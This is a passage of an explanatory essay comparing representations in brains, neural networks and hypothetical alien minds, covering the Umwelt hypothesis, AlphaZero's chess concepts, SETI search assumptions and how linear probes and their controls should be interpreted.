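Comparing one person's brain with another's gives a useful standard for judging these results. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026), Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla tested whether they could translate between eight people's brain responses without using any picture that more than one of them had seen. For each person, they trained a program to turn fMRI responses into embeddings that stayed the same when the person saw a picture again. They then used mini-vec2vec, the method for translating between text models without paired examples, to find a rotation from each person's embeddings to every other person's.

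The rotations were tested on 515 pictures that all eight people had seen but that were not used in training. Given one person's response to a picture, the method picked out another person's response to the same picture 78 per cent of the time. Combining the rotations into one system shared by all eight people raised this to 82 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent by chance. The brains' responses therefore have enough geometry in common for a computer to align them without being told which ones go together.

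The same researchers tried to translate from four neural networks to the brains, this time with paired examples. The best network reached 51 per cent, or 29 per cent when the translation could be little more than a rotation. The comparison somewhat favours the brains, because the same kind of program produced all eight people's embeddings and the researchers used only each network's final layer. Still, people's brains seem to resemble each other considerably more than they resemble these networks.

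Höfling and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 47 vision models and ten people watching three-second videos. Models with very different designs, training data and goals tied for the best match with the brain. In linear prediction, the best models predicted most visual regions at least as well as another person's brain did. But some of these models predicted early and later visual regions about equally well. A good model of an early region shouldn't predict later regions equally well, because they respond to more complex features.

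They therefore compared each region's activity with that of every other visual region. The patterns of similarity were very consistent from person to person. No model reproduced them as well as other people's brains did, and some of the models with the best ordinary scores did badly. Evidently, a flexible formula can be used to extract information about a brain region from a network that organises that information quite differently.

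*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) gives another reason not to read too much into a high score. It reports an attempt to make a language model more brain-like by training it to match people's brain responses to 627 sentences. Most of the improvement in the model's alignment score did not depend on information from the brain. The score began at 0.095 and rose to about 0.31 when the model was trained on substitute targets, built in the same way but without that information. Training on the real brain data instead added only 0.028 more.

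### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues would expect the remaining differences between brains and networks to shrink as networks improve, because they think there is one best way to represent the world. The alternative starts with the Umwelt, the world as an animal perceives it, a concept the biologist Jakob von Uexküll introduced in the early twentieth century. In his best-known example, a tick waits on a plant until it smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off. It then drops and finds a place to bite by touch and warmth. Its Umwelt leaves out nearly everything else around it, including meadows, clouds and birdsong.

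Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a system's representations are determined by its Umwelt, meaning the constraints that its surroundings, senses, body, goals and energy supply place on what it can sense and do and what it needs. A network's Umwelt consists of its design, training data and training goal. Two systems will have similar representations where their constraints overlap and different ones where they don't. The differences need not be mistakes, since each system may have the representation that best suits its needs.

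Seeing in more detail isn't always better for an animal. People see sharply only in a small area at the centre of their vision, and Bosch and colleagues cite an estimate that seeing everything that sharply would take a brain about ten times larger. An animal with such a brain would represent the world more faithfully, but it might not find enough food to sustain it.

Bosch and colleagues offer evidence from other species, differences between people, and artificial networks. Bees see ultraviolet markings on flowers but can't see red, migrating birds sense the Earth's magnetic field, and Bogong moths have visual neurons that work as a star compass. Learning to read produces a brain region that responds to written words, and people who played a lot of Pokémon as children developed a region that responds to Pokémon. Vision models often rely on texture where people rely on shape, and models that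 perform better don't always match the brain better.

Animals and people provide good evidence that many differences are useful. The evidence from networks is weaker, because Bosch and colleagues include differences between networks that vary only in their random starting weights. These networks have the same design, data and goal, so their Umwelten are identical and the hypothesis doesn't explain why they differ. Their differences look more like accidental variation, which is the explanation the hypothesis was supposed to replace.

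The hypothesis could also become too flexible to test. Bosch and colleagues explain the separate evolution of light-sensing cells in different animals by constraints that "overlap on a deeper structural level". If they can find an overlap whenever two systems agree and a mismatch whenever two disagree, no result could count against the hypothesis. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance which constraints matter for which representations.

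### The realist reply

Bosch and colleagues use the term "realists" for their opponents, who think the world has a structure of its own that a good enough mind will discover. Realists can accept the evidence about bees and moths, because Huh and colleagues made their claim about systems with plenty of capacity and data, and a moth has little of either. Its star compass may represent a small part of the world's structure. Realism also offers a simple explanation of why networks develop similar representations without being designed to. Bosch and colleagues answer that a bee with a bigger brain and more experience would still not have human representations, because it would still have a bee's body and needs. They admit that this is a prediction, and no such bee exists to test it.

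Both sides agree that some representations may be universal. Bosch and colleagues point out that sight, touch, whiskers and echoes can all reveal a solid object in the way, so perhaps every animal that moves around represents obstacles. The two sides disagree about how many other representations are universal.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a mathematical argument for convergence that doesn't depend on realism. The argument develops the idea that a harder task has fewer good solutions, so two systems that solve it are more likely to be alike. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if a linear formula can convert one network's values into another's at two successive layers, the individual units the task requires must also match, apart from their scale. This is because a unit that replaces negative totals with zero has a kink in its response where the total crosses zero.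 A linear formula can't remove a kink, so the other network must have one in the same place. If the task requires at least 30 of a layer's 100 units, at least 30 per cent of the units must have a match.

They also prove that when networks with no redundant units agree at a late layer, they almost always agree at the earlier layers too. They conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable when both have found minimal solutions to a sufficiently hard task. They acknowledge that it is unknown whether either has done so. The clock-arithmetic networks have surplus circles, which suggests that training need not produce minimal solutions.

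Even if brains and networks are minimal, the theorems apply only to two systems that solve the same task. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish this from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which covers different tasks in the same world, where they expect weaker agreement. Their result therefore fits the view of Bosch and colleagues about as well as it fits the realists' view, since a bee finding nectar and a human holding a conversation share a world but perform different tasks.

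The dispute repeats the one between Sagan and Drake, who expected a shared world to produce a shared science, and Rescher, who thought that inquirers' senses and needs would also shape their science. Both fields have biased samples too. SETI can only find species that build transmitters, and researchers have mostly compared brains with networks that people built for human purposes. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their 162 models. When they trained nine models to judge similarity more as people do, the dimensions of eight became more "universal". We would expect this result if people and networks are both approaching the truth, but also if the "universal" dimensions are mostly human ones.

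### Bees and bats

Bees interest SETI researchers because they are the closest thing to an alien that anyone can study. VICE's *Do bees hold the key to communicating with aliens* reports that humans and honeybees diverged more than 600 million years ago. Their brains are very different, yet researchers have taught bees to add and subtract one. According to Monash Lens' *Can we use bees as a model of intelligent alien life*, this ability "theoretically allows bees to represent all of the natural numbers", so mathematics might become a universal language.

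That is a long way from adding one, as Minsky's simplest machines showed. The researchers also chose the problem and rewarded the bees for solving it, so the experiment shows what bees can learn, not what they would discover by themselves. Howard, Dyer and Greentree, who work on bee mathematics and its lessons for SETI, leave open whether different species would develop different approaches to mathematics, "akin to dialects in language".

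Finding out whether bees use number requires some knowledge of their Umwelt, the world as they perceive it. The neuroscientist Mirko Zanon told Popular Science, in *Honeybees understand basic math*, that criticism of the bee experiments fails "when you consider the biology of the animal". Pictures that look clearly different to us may look alike to a bee, and vice versa, so a researcher who designs a test around human vision may credit the bee with the wrong concept.

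Nagel (1974) points out in *What is it like to be a bat?* that bats can use sonar to distinguish distance, size, shape, movement and texture about as precisely as we can by sight. But sonar doesn't work like any human sense, so we have no reason to think it feels like anything we can imagine. Picturing ourselves hanging upside down and catching insects in our mouths would tell us only what it would be like for us to behave like a bat. Nagel adds that experience probably exists on other planets in forms we can't imagine at all.

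Nagel's essay makes a claim about experience, not representation, so it does not show that alien minds must be beyond our understanding, as people sometimes assume. A bat and a person could both treat two moths as alike and a moth and a leaf as different, and a researcher could match their representations without knowing how an echo feels. Nagel also imagines a Martian scientist with no sense of sight, who could understand lightning as a physical event but would never grasp the place it has in our experience. The Martian could share our physics of lightning and exchange predictions with us, which is most of what Sagan and Drake hoped for. The bat is therefore a weaker case for Bosch and colleagues than it first appears, because they need evidence that bats group things differently from us, not only that bats experience them differently.

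### An experiment that could separate the two sides

| | If there is one best representation | If the Umwelt determines representations |
|---|---|---|
| Why systems differ | Each makes its own errors | Each has adapted to its own constraints |
| More capacity and data | Differences shrink towards zero | Differences remain wherever constraints differ |
| Networks with a bat's senses and goals | Become more like human brains as they improve | Form a cluster of their own that partly overlaps with ours |

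Bosch and colleagues propose testing these predictions on much less human-centred networks, with different designs and goals, trained on data such as echoes or smells. Comparing a network trained on echoes with one trained on photographs wouldn't settle the matter alone, because echoes contain no information about colour, so even a realist would expect some disagreement.

A fairer experiment would vary the senses and the goals separately. Researchers could simulate a wood at night and train four groups of networks in it, two on images and two on echoes. In each pair, one group would learn a wide range of tasks that matter to people, such as naming objects and describing scenes, and the other would learn a wide range that matter to bats, such as intercepting moths and finding a roost. The important comparison is between groups with the same senses and different goals, because they would have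 the same information. If these groups came to agree with each other as closely as networks within one group do, the realists would be right. If their agreement levelled off well below that, however large the networks became, goals would matter in the way Bosch and colleagues claim.

Mahner and colleagues have already made a small version of this comparison, using 25 networks of the same design, each trained on the same pictures of indoor scenes but for a different task. The networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had more widely shared dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise from a picture. So goals matter when each network has only one. A realist would also expect this, because many different representations can support a single narrow task. The networks in the simulated wood would therefore need many tasks each.

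The researchers would also have to check whether the remaining differences were useful. They could remove a dimension that only the moth-hunting networks had and see whether those networks caught fewer moths. If the networks did catch fewer, the dimension was an adaptation, as Bosch and colleagues predict. If they caught just as many, it was probably an accident of training.

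## Inherited concepts and independently discovered ones

Nearly every network that researchers have compared with people learned from something people made, so any concepts it shares with us may have come from us. Biologists face a similar problem when they find the same trait in two species. A bat's wing and a human arm have the same arrangement of bones because bats and humans inherited it from a common ancestor. Bats and insects both have wings, but their last common ancestor had none, so wings evolved separately in each line. Biologists attribute the first similarity to common descent and the second to convergence.

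Only convergence is good evidence that a trait would appear again elsewhere. Suppose a lineage has an even chance of acquiring some trait by accident. There is then an even chance that ten species descended from one ancestor all have it, because they inherited it from that ancestor. But ten lineages that each started without the trait have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of all acquiring it by accident. If all ten have it, something about their circumstances probably favours it. The same reasoning applies to minds, so a thousand people who learned a concept from each other count as one case.

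The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1989 that if we could replay the "tape of life", evolution would take a radically different path. We can't replay it, and we know of only one history of life. In *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, Powell and Mariscal (2015) consider how well cases of convergence, where similar traits evolved separately within that history, can stand in for replays. They conclude that some can, but object to treating every case as equally good evidence. Dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved flippers separately, but both started with four limbs inherited from a distant common ancestor. A swimmer with no limbs to modify might have evolved something else. Evolution could therefore be predictable within a group of related animals even if it is unpredictable across life as a whole.

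### One intelligent species in 50 billion

The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson turned this kind of reasoning against SETI in *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (1964). He accepted that life probably exists elsewhere but thought a mind like ours depends on a long chain of accidents. He called the search "a gamble at the most adverse odds with history" (quoted on daviddarling.info). But Simpson used "humanoid" in two ways. He defined it as any organism intelligent enough to communicate with us, then estimated the chance of "duplicating man", which is far smaller than the chance of such an organism evolving.

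The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr made a more careful case in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996). Eyes have evolved independently scores of times, but high intelligence has evolved only once, in one of perhaps 50 billion species that have lived on Earth. Mayr saw two possible reasons. Natural selection may not favour high intelligence, since millions of species do well without it, or high intelligence may be extraordinarily hard to acquire, partly because brains use so much energy.

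Sagan replied that SETI needs only the "functional equivalent" of humans, meaning any creature that can build and operate a radio telescope. Each evolutionary path to such a creature may be unlikely, but there may be a great many paths. Sagan also thought Mayr was inconsistent about extrapolating from Earth. If we can extrapolate from one planet, we should expect other planets like ours to have enormous numbers of species too, and at least one of them to develop technology. Otherwise, we can't infer anything about other planets from the figure of one in 50 billion.

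Sagan was right that the chance that intelligence evolves on a given planet matters more than the chance per species. But we can't estimate that chance from Earth either, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved at least once, however rare such planets are. Mayr's 50 billion species also aren't 50 billion independent trials, since they are all related.

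The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris disagrees with Simpson. In *The non-prevalence of humanoids*, a chapter named after Simpson's paper, Conway Morris (2003) points to the farming and warfare of ants as striking cases of convergence. An abstract for a University of Edinburgh lecture on the same theme describes an "eerie predictability" in evolution, from molecules to social systems. These examples show that separate lineages arrive at similar behaviour, but not that they arrive at similar ideas, since an ant can tend a crop of fungus without having any concept of a crop. The animals that seem cleverest to us, such as apes, dolphins and crows, also share the basic plan of the vertebrate brain.

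No other known species has a science that we could compare with ours. An AI system could partly provide that comparison, but only if it didn't get its concepts from us.

### What language models inherit

Two language models that share the concept of irony probably both acquired it from human sentences, much as two species can inherit a trait from a common ancestor. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* points out that models of English and of Portuguese both place the word for "dragon" near the words for "serpent" and "monster". Dragons don't exist, so this similarity must come from people who told similar stories.

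Photographs are less independent of human perception than they seem, because people designed cameras for human eyes. An ordinary colour photograph records only light with wavelengths of about 380 to 780 nanometres. It is usually taken from about the height of a human head, and common file formats discard details that people don't notice. A species that flew or lived in deep water would have made very different pictures. The paper argues that when a vision model and a language model agree, the agreement may reflect the world as humans experience it rather than the world itself.

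The paper also suggests that some of the agreement may come from the methods that turn data into lists of numbers. It compares these methods to a ZIP program, which gives a spreadsheet and a photograph the same format although they have little in common. One popular training method pulls matching items together and spreads the rest evenly over the surface of a sphere. Two networks trained this way may be easy to align partly because the method gave both sets of data the same overall shape. Researchers can test this by checking whether a different method reduces the agreement.

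Inherited concepts help interpretability research. A researcher checking whether a language model is planning a deception doesn't need to know whether the model learned its concept of deception from novels or developed it independently. The origin does matter when someone uses language models as evidence about other minds, including future AI systems that learn less from people.

### Networks that have learned nothing

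The most direct way to find out how much similarity comes from a network's design is to compare untrained networks. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models from eight families using 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, then repeated the comparison with random weights in place of the trained ones.

| | Trained models | Untrained models |
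|---|---|---|
| CKA, which compares all the similarities at once | 0.612 | 0.864 |
| Share of the five nearest neighbours in common | 0.435 | 0.592 |

The untrained networks were more alike on both measures. The CKA result alone would be weak evidence, because wide layers inflate CKA, but they hardly inflate the neighbour score. Two untrained networks shared about three of a question's five nearest neighbours.

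Usama and Chang conclude that training makes language models less similar, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared design and shared data. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts the opposite. But networks may be similar for different reasons before and after training. Two questions that share most of their words will probably produce similar activations in almost any network, even one with random weights. Training could replace much of this similarity based on wording with a smaller amount based on meaning. The similarity score would then fall even though the networks had come to share more concepts.

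The result therefore shows that a high similarity score can't establish that trained models share learned concepts, though it doesn't rule out that they do. A better test would use sentences with similar wording but different meanings, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Comparisons between vision and language models are less prone to this problem, because a photograph of a dog doesn't look like the word "dog".

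Another result in the same study counts against the idea that models agree because they have found the truth. The trained models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong, with a CKA of 0.897, than on questions that most got right, where it was 0.830. Mathematics was the exception, with a score of 0.89 for easy problems and 0.76 for hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct procedures, so the models that succeed have to work in similar ways, while a question about science can have several good lines of reasoning. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results and say it needs testing. It fits the argument that systems are more likely to be alike when their task has few good solutions.

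### Chess without human games

DeepMind's AlphaZero is a much better candidate for independent discovery. It learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random weights, and never saw a game played by people. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these to explore how the game might continue. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search favoured and the results of the games. AlphaZero became stronger than any human player.

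*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. It treated a concept as a rule that assigns a number to every position. One rule gives 1 if the player has two bishops on squares of different colours and 0 otherwise. Other concepts vary by degree, such as how freely a player's pieces can move.

The researchers took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that adds up separate scores for features such as material (the value of the pieces on the board), mobility, threats and king safety. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks (one piece attacks two others), pins (a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one) and arrangements of pawns.

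For each concept they trained probes on AlphaZero's activations. At the end of each of its 20 main layers the network has 16,384 activations, written *z*. The probe multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

predicted value = *w* · *z* + *b*

where *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a fixed offset. For yes-or-no concepts, a further step turns the result into a probability. Training made the predictions as accurate as possible while penalising large weights, which pushed most of the weights to zero. The probe therefore had to rely on a small part of the layer and had little room to work out the concept by itself.

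McGrath and colleagues trained each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from recorded human games and tested it on others. They scored the graded concepts by

*r*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

so a perfect probe scores 1 and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. They repeated this for every layer and for many versions of the network saved during training, which showed where each concept could be read and when it appeared.

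Two other comparisons helped rule out trivial explanations. Probes trained on the raw board description showed which concepts needed no computation by the network, and probes trained on random numbers showed whether a probe could fit anything it was given. The earliest saved versions of the network also served as an untrained baseline, which most studies of language models lack.

Early in training, probes could read almost nothing of Stockfish's overall score for a position from the network. They began to improve substantially after about 16,000 of the million training steps. By 64,000 steps, *r*² was above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards, and it levelled off at about 128,000 steps. Many other concepts began to emerge at around 32,000 steps. The network also came to encode whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so it represented something about the opponent's possible moves. A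 second training run produced a very similar pattern.

McGrath and colleagues also examined how the concepts related to AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. When they predicted that estimate from the number of each kind of piece, the weights settled close to the values beginners learn, with a queen worth more than a rook and a rook more than a bishop. Material became important first, at about 16,000 training steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 and later.

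Before seeing the measurements, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the researchers, reached a similar conclusion by looking at sample games between versions from different stages of training. The version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 mainly by valuing pieces better, while the version from 64,000 steps understood king safety better.

### Where AlphaZero went its own way

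Some human concepts hardly showed up, especially ones about pawns, though the probes may have been badly suited to these because there are so many pawns on the board. Other concepts were there in a different form. AlphaZero and Stockfish both have something like the concept of being ahead, for example, but they apply it differently in some positions. Among the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score, McGrath and colleagues found 12 positions that the probe rated as much better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's score can ignore this because a separate part of the program follows exchanges of pieces to the end, while AlphaZero's network apparently took the capture into account.

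AlphaZero's choice of openings also developed differently from that of human players. In nearly all recorded games from before 1800, White starts by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players tried more openings over the following centuries. AlphaZero started by treating all 20 possible first moves as equally good and then narrowed them down.

AlphaZero also made different choices in different training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies at the third move, and neither is clearly better. Two of four runs strongly preferred one of them, the Berlin defence, and the other two strongly preferred the other. Human players long underrated the Berlin defence, until Kramnik made it fashionable. AlphaZero seems to show both Conway Morris's convergence and Gould's contingency. Every successful player has to learn that a queen is worth more than a pawn, but when two moves are about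 equally good, accidents early in training can determine which one the system prefers.

McGrath and colleagues caution that there is no probe score at which a concept definitely counts as present. A probe may have found something that usually accompanies a concept rather than the concept itself, and reading a concept from the network doesn't show that the network uses it. They considered altering activations to check this, but warned that doing so might push the network into states it never normally enters. They also sorted each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without choosing concepts in advance. Some patterns clearly showed possible moves, but most in the later layers remain unexplained. So we know that AlphaZero's network contains many human concepts, but not how much of the network they account for. Later researchers looked in AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack.

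AlphaZero also had more in common with human players than its training without human games might suggest. People invented chess, and they gave AlphaZero its rules, its board and its goal. They built some of this into the network itself. The input has a separate 8-by-8 grid for each kind of piece on each side, and every main layer keeps the same 8-by-8 layout, so the network did not have to learn that a rook differs from a knight or that some squares are next to each other. The positions used to test the probes came from human games, in which pieces are usually arranged in ways that make sense to people. A fork might be harder to detect in the stranger positions that two beginners or two machines would reach.

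The built-in grid and rules did not give AlphaZero the ideas of king safety or mobility. The untrained network had both, and the more complex concepts still took tens of thousands of training steps to appear. This is good evidence that a learner can arrive at many human concepts without human examples if it faces the same task as humans in the same small world.

### Models of matter

Chess is a human invention, so an alien would have no reason to know it. Atoms are a better subject because humans did not invent them. Kakar's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a study by Zhenzhu Li and Aron Walsh, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They studied seven models that predict how atoms behave inside materials, which otherwise requires slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Different groups had developed the models independently, with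 different designs and data.

Each model represents an atom and its surroundings in its own format. To compare the models, Li and Walsh described the atoms relative to the same set of reference cases, called anchors. Similarly, a town can be described by its distances from Paris, Rome and Berlin on any map, whichever way up the map is. All seven models organised the atoms in very similar ways. The shared pattern included trends from the periodic table, in which elements with similar chemical behaviour recur at regular intervals.

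This suggests that predicting how atoms behave is enough to make the periodic trends useful, even without training on chemistry textbooks, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to discuss chemistry with aliens. But the models aren't fully independent of human science. People chose which materials to include, and models of this kind usually learn from energies and forces that people have calculated with quantum mechanics. Their input also usually labels each atom with its element, so they don't have to discover that there are elements. Kakar's article mentions no comparison with untrained models, which would show how much of the shared pattern came from the design of the models and the choice of anchors.

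### Ranking the evidence

The comparisons can be ordered by how much the two sides share besides the world itself, starting with those that share the most.

| Comparison | What the two sides share | What agreement would support |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | Much of the same human text, and usually the same type of network | Similar training leads to similar representations |
| A vision model and a language model | Pictures and text that people made | Human pictures and human writing have some structure in common |
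| Two models of materials | Materials that people selected, and data based on human physics | Predicting atoms favours certain chemical groupings |
| AlphaZero and human chess players | The rules, the board and the goal | Playing chess well favours many human chess concepts |
| Humans and an alien species | Possibly nothing | The world itself favours the concept |

Nobody has any evidence of the kind in the last row. How to rank the two rows above it depends on the question. AlphaZero is more independent of human data because it produced its own experience, but the models of materials are about something that exists everywhere in the universe. Neither comes close to showing that an alien would share our concepts in general, but both show that human examples aren't always necessary, which no language model could show.

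A better test would need a world that nobody has concepts for yet. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* proposes simulated environments in which researchers know and control the hidden factors. Researchers could go further and give such a world unfamiliar laws, then have people and networks separately learn to survive in it. The people would write down the new concepts they found useful, and researchers would turn each one into a rule that assigns a number to every situation, as McGrath and colleagues did with chess concepts.

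The networks should have several different designs, because ten networks of the same design are more like siblings than separate species. They should receive their inputs in a scrambled order, so that the format doesn't reveal which places are next to each other. Each would need an untrained copy for comparison, and the test situations should come from neither the people's play nor the networks'. Researchers should also alter the activations that seem to carry a concept and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

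The people would still start with ordinary concepts learned over a lifetime, such as objects and causes, so finding those in the networks too would be interesting but hard to interpret. The most informative result would be a concept that no one had before the experiment but that both the people and most of the network designs came to use.

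## What probes for human concepts can and cannot show

Researchers found king safety and mobility in AlphaZero because they probed for them. If the network also relied on an idea that no chess player has had, the same probes would have missed it. Critics make a similar complaint about SETI, where searchers mostly look for the kind of signal that humans would send.

### Looking for signals like our own

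Some SETI researchers hope that AI will remove this bias. Claire Webb, an anthropologist who has studied the Breakthrough Listen scientists, doubts it. Webb told Live Science that people train these programs on signals they think an alien might produce, and so pass on their own assumptions. Webb also thinks most SETI research assumes "commensurability", meaning that aliens would understand the universe much as we do and could discuss it with us. Djorgovski points out that radio searches work only if aliens want to announce themselves, use Earth's mid-twentieth-century technology and do so in ways we can understand, which Djorgovski considers highly unlikely.

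The standard radio search depends on such assumptions. Croft (2026) explains in *The Robots are Coming* that Breakthrough Listen's main program looks for very narrow-band signals whose frequency drifts over time. No known natural process in space produces such narrow signals, and a planet's motion would make the frequency of a transmitter's signal drift. The program is worse at detecting signals of other shapes. Researchers train and test newer programs by adding simulated signals to real recordings, because spacecraft such as Voyager provide almost the only genuine examples. Croft concedes that finding the simulated signals doesn't show that a program would find every possible kind.

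In Vakoch's NASA volume, the archaeologist Paul Wason describes a case where preconceptions hid evidence of intelligence for centuries. European farmers must often have turned up stone axes and arrowheads, but nobody seems to have written about them before the sixteenth century. Some people then called them elf-shot, while the naturalist Ulisse Aldrovandi thought they formed in dark clouds when thunder and lightning mixed with metallic matter. Scholars finally recognised them as tools by comparing them with those of Native Americans. The story supports the critics, because people overlooked what they weren't expecting, but it also supports the searchers, because people needed a familiar example to recognise the tools.

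Two other chapters describe the risks that follow a partial success. The anthropologist John Traphagan discusses Ruth Benedict's study of Japan, written for the US government during the Second World War. Benedict couldn't go there, so she relied on interviews, many conducted by other people, with Japanese Americans in internment camps, and fitted the results into a theory from her earlier book. Her account shaped Western scholarship on Japan for decades. Ben Finney and Jerry Bentley describe how European scholars learned to read the numbers and calendars in Mayan inscriptions first, which encouraged them to believe that the other signs also stood directly for ideas, but most don't.

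The searchers reply that they have to start somewhere. As the veteran SETI scientist Jill Tarter often says, "We reserve the right to get smarter." Haqq-Misra (2026), in *Framing the Possibility Space for Technosignature Searches*, traces the argument to the old joke about a drunkard who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. At the 1971 SETI conference, Francis Crick reportedly said, "You can only look where the light is." The philosopher Abraham Kaplan, who published the joke in 1964, also defended the drunkard, writing that it can make sense to test an unlikely hypothesis first "because it is easier to refute if false".

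Haqq-Misra distinguishes signals our instruments can't detect from signals they can detect but we wouldn't recognise. Someone who has a neural network's weights can inspect every number in it, so only the second problem remains. That makes Crick's excuse weaker for interpretability than for SETI.

### Fitting a probe

A linear probe for stripes, like the probes used on AlphaZero, has one weight for each number in an activation, plus an offset. If the activation contains 768 numbers, the probe has 769 adjustable numbers. The researcher labels some photographs as striped or plain, fits the probe to them, and tests it on new photographs.

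The last step is essential because a probe can succeed on the photographs used to fit it even when their labels are random. Suppose a researcher labels 500 photographs "striped" or "plain" by tossing a coin. A perfect probe would give +1 for every "striped" photograph and −1 for every "plain" one. That makes 500 equations, but the probe has 769 adjustable numbers. Unless some photographs' activations are exact combinations of others, a solution exists for each of the 2⁵⁰⁰ possible labelings.

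If each activation had only two numbers, each photograph would be a point on a sheet of paper, and the probe would be a straight line with "striped" on one side. A straight line can produce all eight possible labellings of three points that don't lie on a line. But if four points form the corners of a square, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. In general, a linear probe can fit any labelling of one more point than it has inputs, which is 769 points in our example. Even with 1,538 points, it can perfectly fit half of all possible labellings.

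On 200 new photographs, the probe fitted to coin tosses would get about 100 right, give or take 7, so a probe that got 150 right would almost certainly have found a real pattern.

A probe for stripes could succeed by detecting dry grass instead, if most of the striped animals in the photographs are zebras. A similar problem arose in 2021, when Breakthrough Listen challenged the public to write programs that could detect simulated alien signals in real telescope data. More than 750 teams entered. According to Croft, the organisers had to restart the contest because of a leak in the test set, and the winning entry then exploited quirks in how they had inserted the signals.

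### Four different conclusions

A good score on new photographs from a probe for stripes supports the claim that the network's activations contain information about stripes. Researchers may also want to conclude that the network encodes this information simply, that it uses the information, or that its concept of stripes matches ours, but these are separate claims that the score does not support.

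The least interesting claim a probe can support is that an activation contains certain information, because the original photograph contains it too. It is a further claim that the network encodes the information in a simple form. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 for striped animals and 0 for plain ones, and another is 1 for brown animals and 0 for the rest. Plotted against each other, the two numbers give the four corners of a square. A linear probe can't pick out the animals that are striped or brown but not both, because they lie at opposite corners. A slightly more complex probe can, but only by computing the combination itself, so its success is little evidence of how the network arranges the information.

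To claim a match with the human concept of stripes, a researcher needs cases that separate stripes from whatever usually accompanies them, such as a zebra in snow, a striped shirt and a plain horse in dry grass.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain the information | A probe beats guessing on new photographs | It may be reading something that goes along with stripes |
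| The network encodes it simply | A linear probe does much better on the activations than on raw pixels or an untrained network | The network may never use it |
| The network uses it | Altering the encoding changes the network's answers as expected | The alteration may have changed other things too |
| It matches the human concept | Agreement on cases chosen to separate stripes from lookalikes | Untested cases may disagree |

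### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. English grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

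A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the random ones. A more complex probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the complex one, so the complex probe's high score on the real labels was much weaker evidence about ELMo. When they shrank the complex probe's middle layer from 1,000 units to 10, its score on the real labels barely changed and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

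Selectivity could also change which layer of a network looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second, 97.2 against 96.6 per cent, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. The first layer may be more accurate only because it makes words easier to identify, since most words have a usual part of speech.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes selectivity as a remedy for misleading probe scores and says that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe used the intended information. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) identifies a problem with the measure. Selectivity assumes that success on random labels can only come from the probe, although the activations themselves may contain what is needed to predict those labels, such as the identity of each word. A high score on random labels therefore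 doesn't show that the activations lack grammatical information.

The best control depends on which shortcut the researcher suspects. For the animal classifier, we could assign "striped" or "plain" at random to each species, so that lions might count as striped and zebras as plain. If a probe learns these labels as easily as the real ones, it may have memorised which label goes with each species. We could then fit the probe on the real labels with tigers left out, and check whether it classifies tigers as striped.

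*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this targeted kind. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when researchers transplant it. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state occurred. The researchers therefore shuffled the success labels among states from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

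### Changing the activations

None of these controls shows that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers often delete the direction the probe found. If *h* is the original activation and *w* is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, the altered activation is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

When researchers try to delete a piece of information from a network, they conclude that the network needed the information if its answers get much worse, and that it didn't if nothing changes. Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion usually leaves the information in place.

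Suppose a network stores a fact *y* twice, so that its activation is (*y*, *y*), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting the direction the probe reads leaves (0, *y*). The network then fails if later layers use the first copy, but still works if they use the second. In both cases a new probe can still read *y* perfectly, so we haven't learned what the network would do without *y*.

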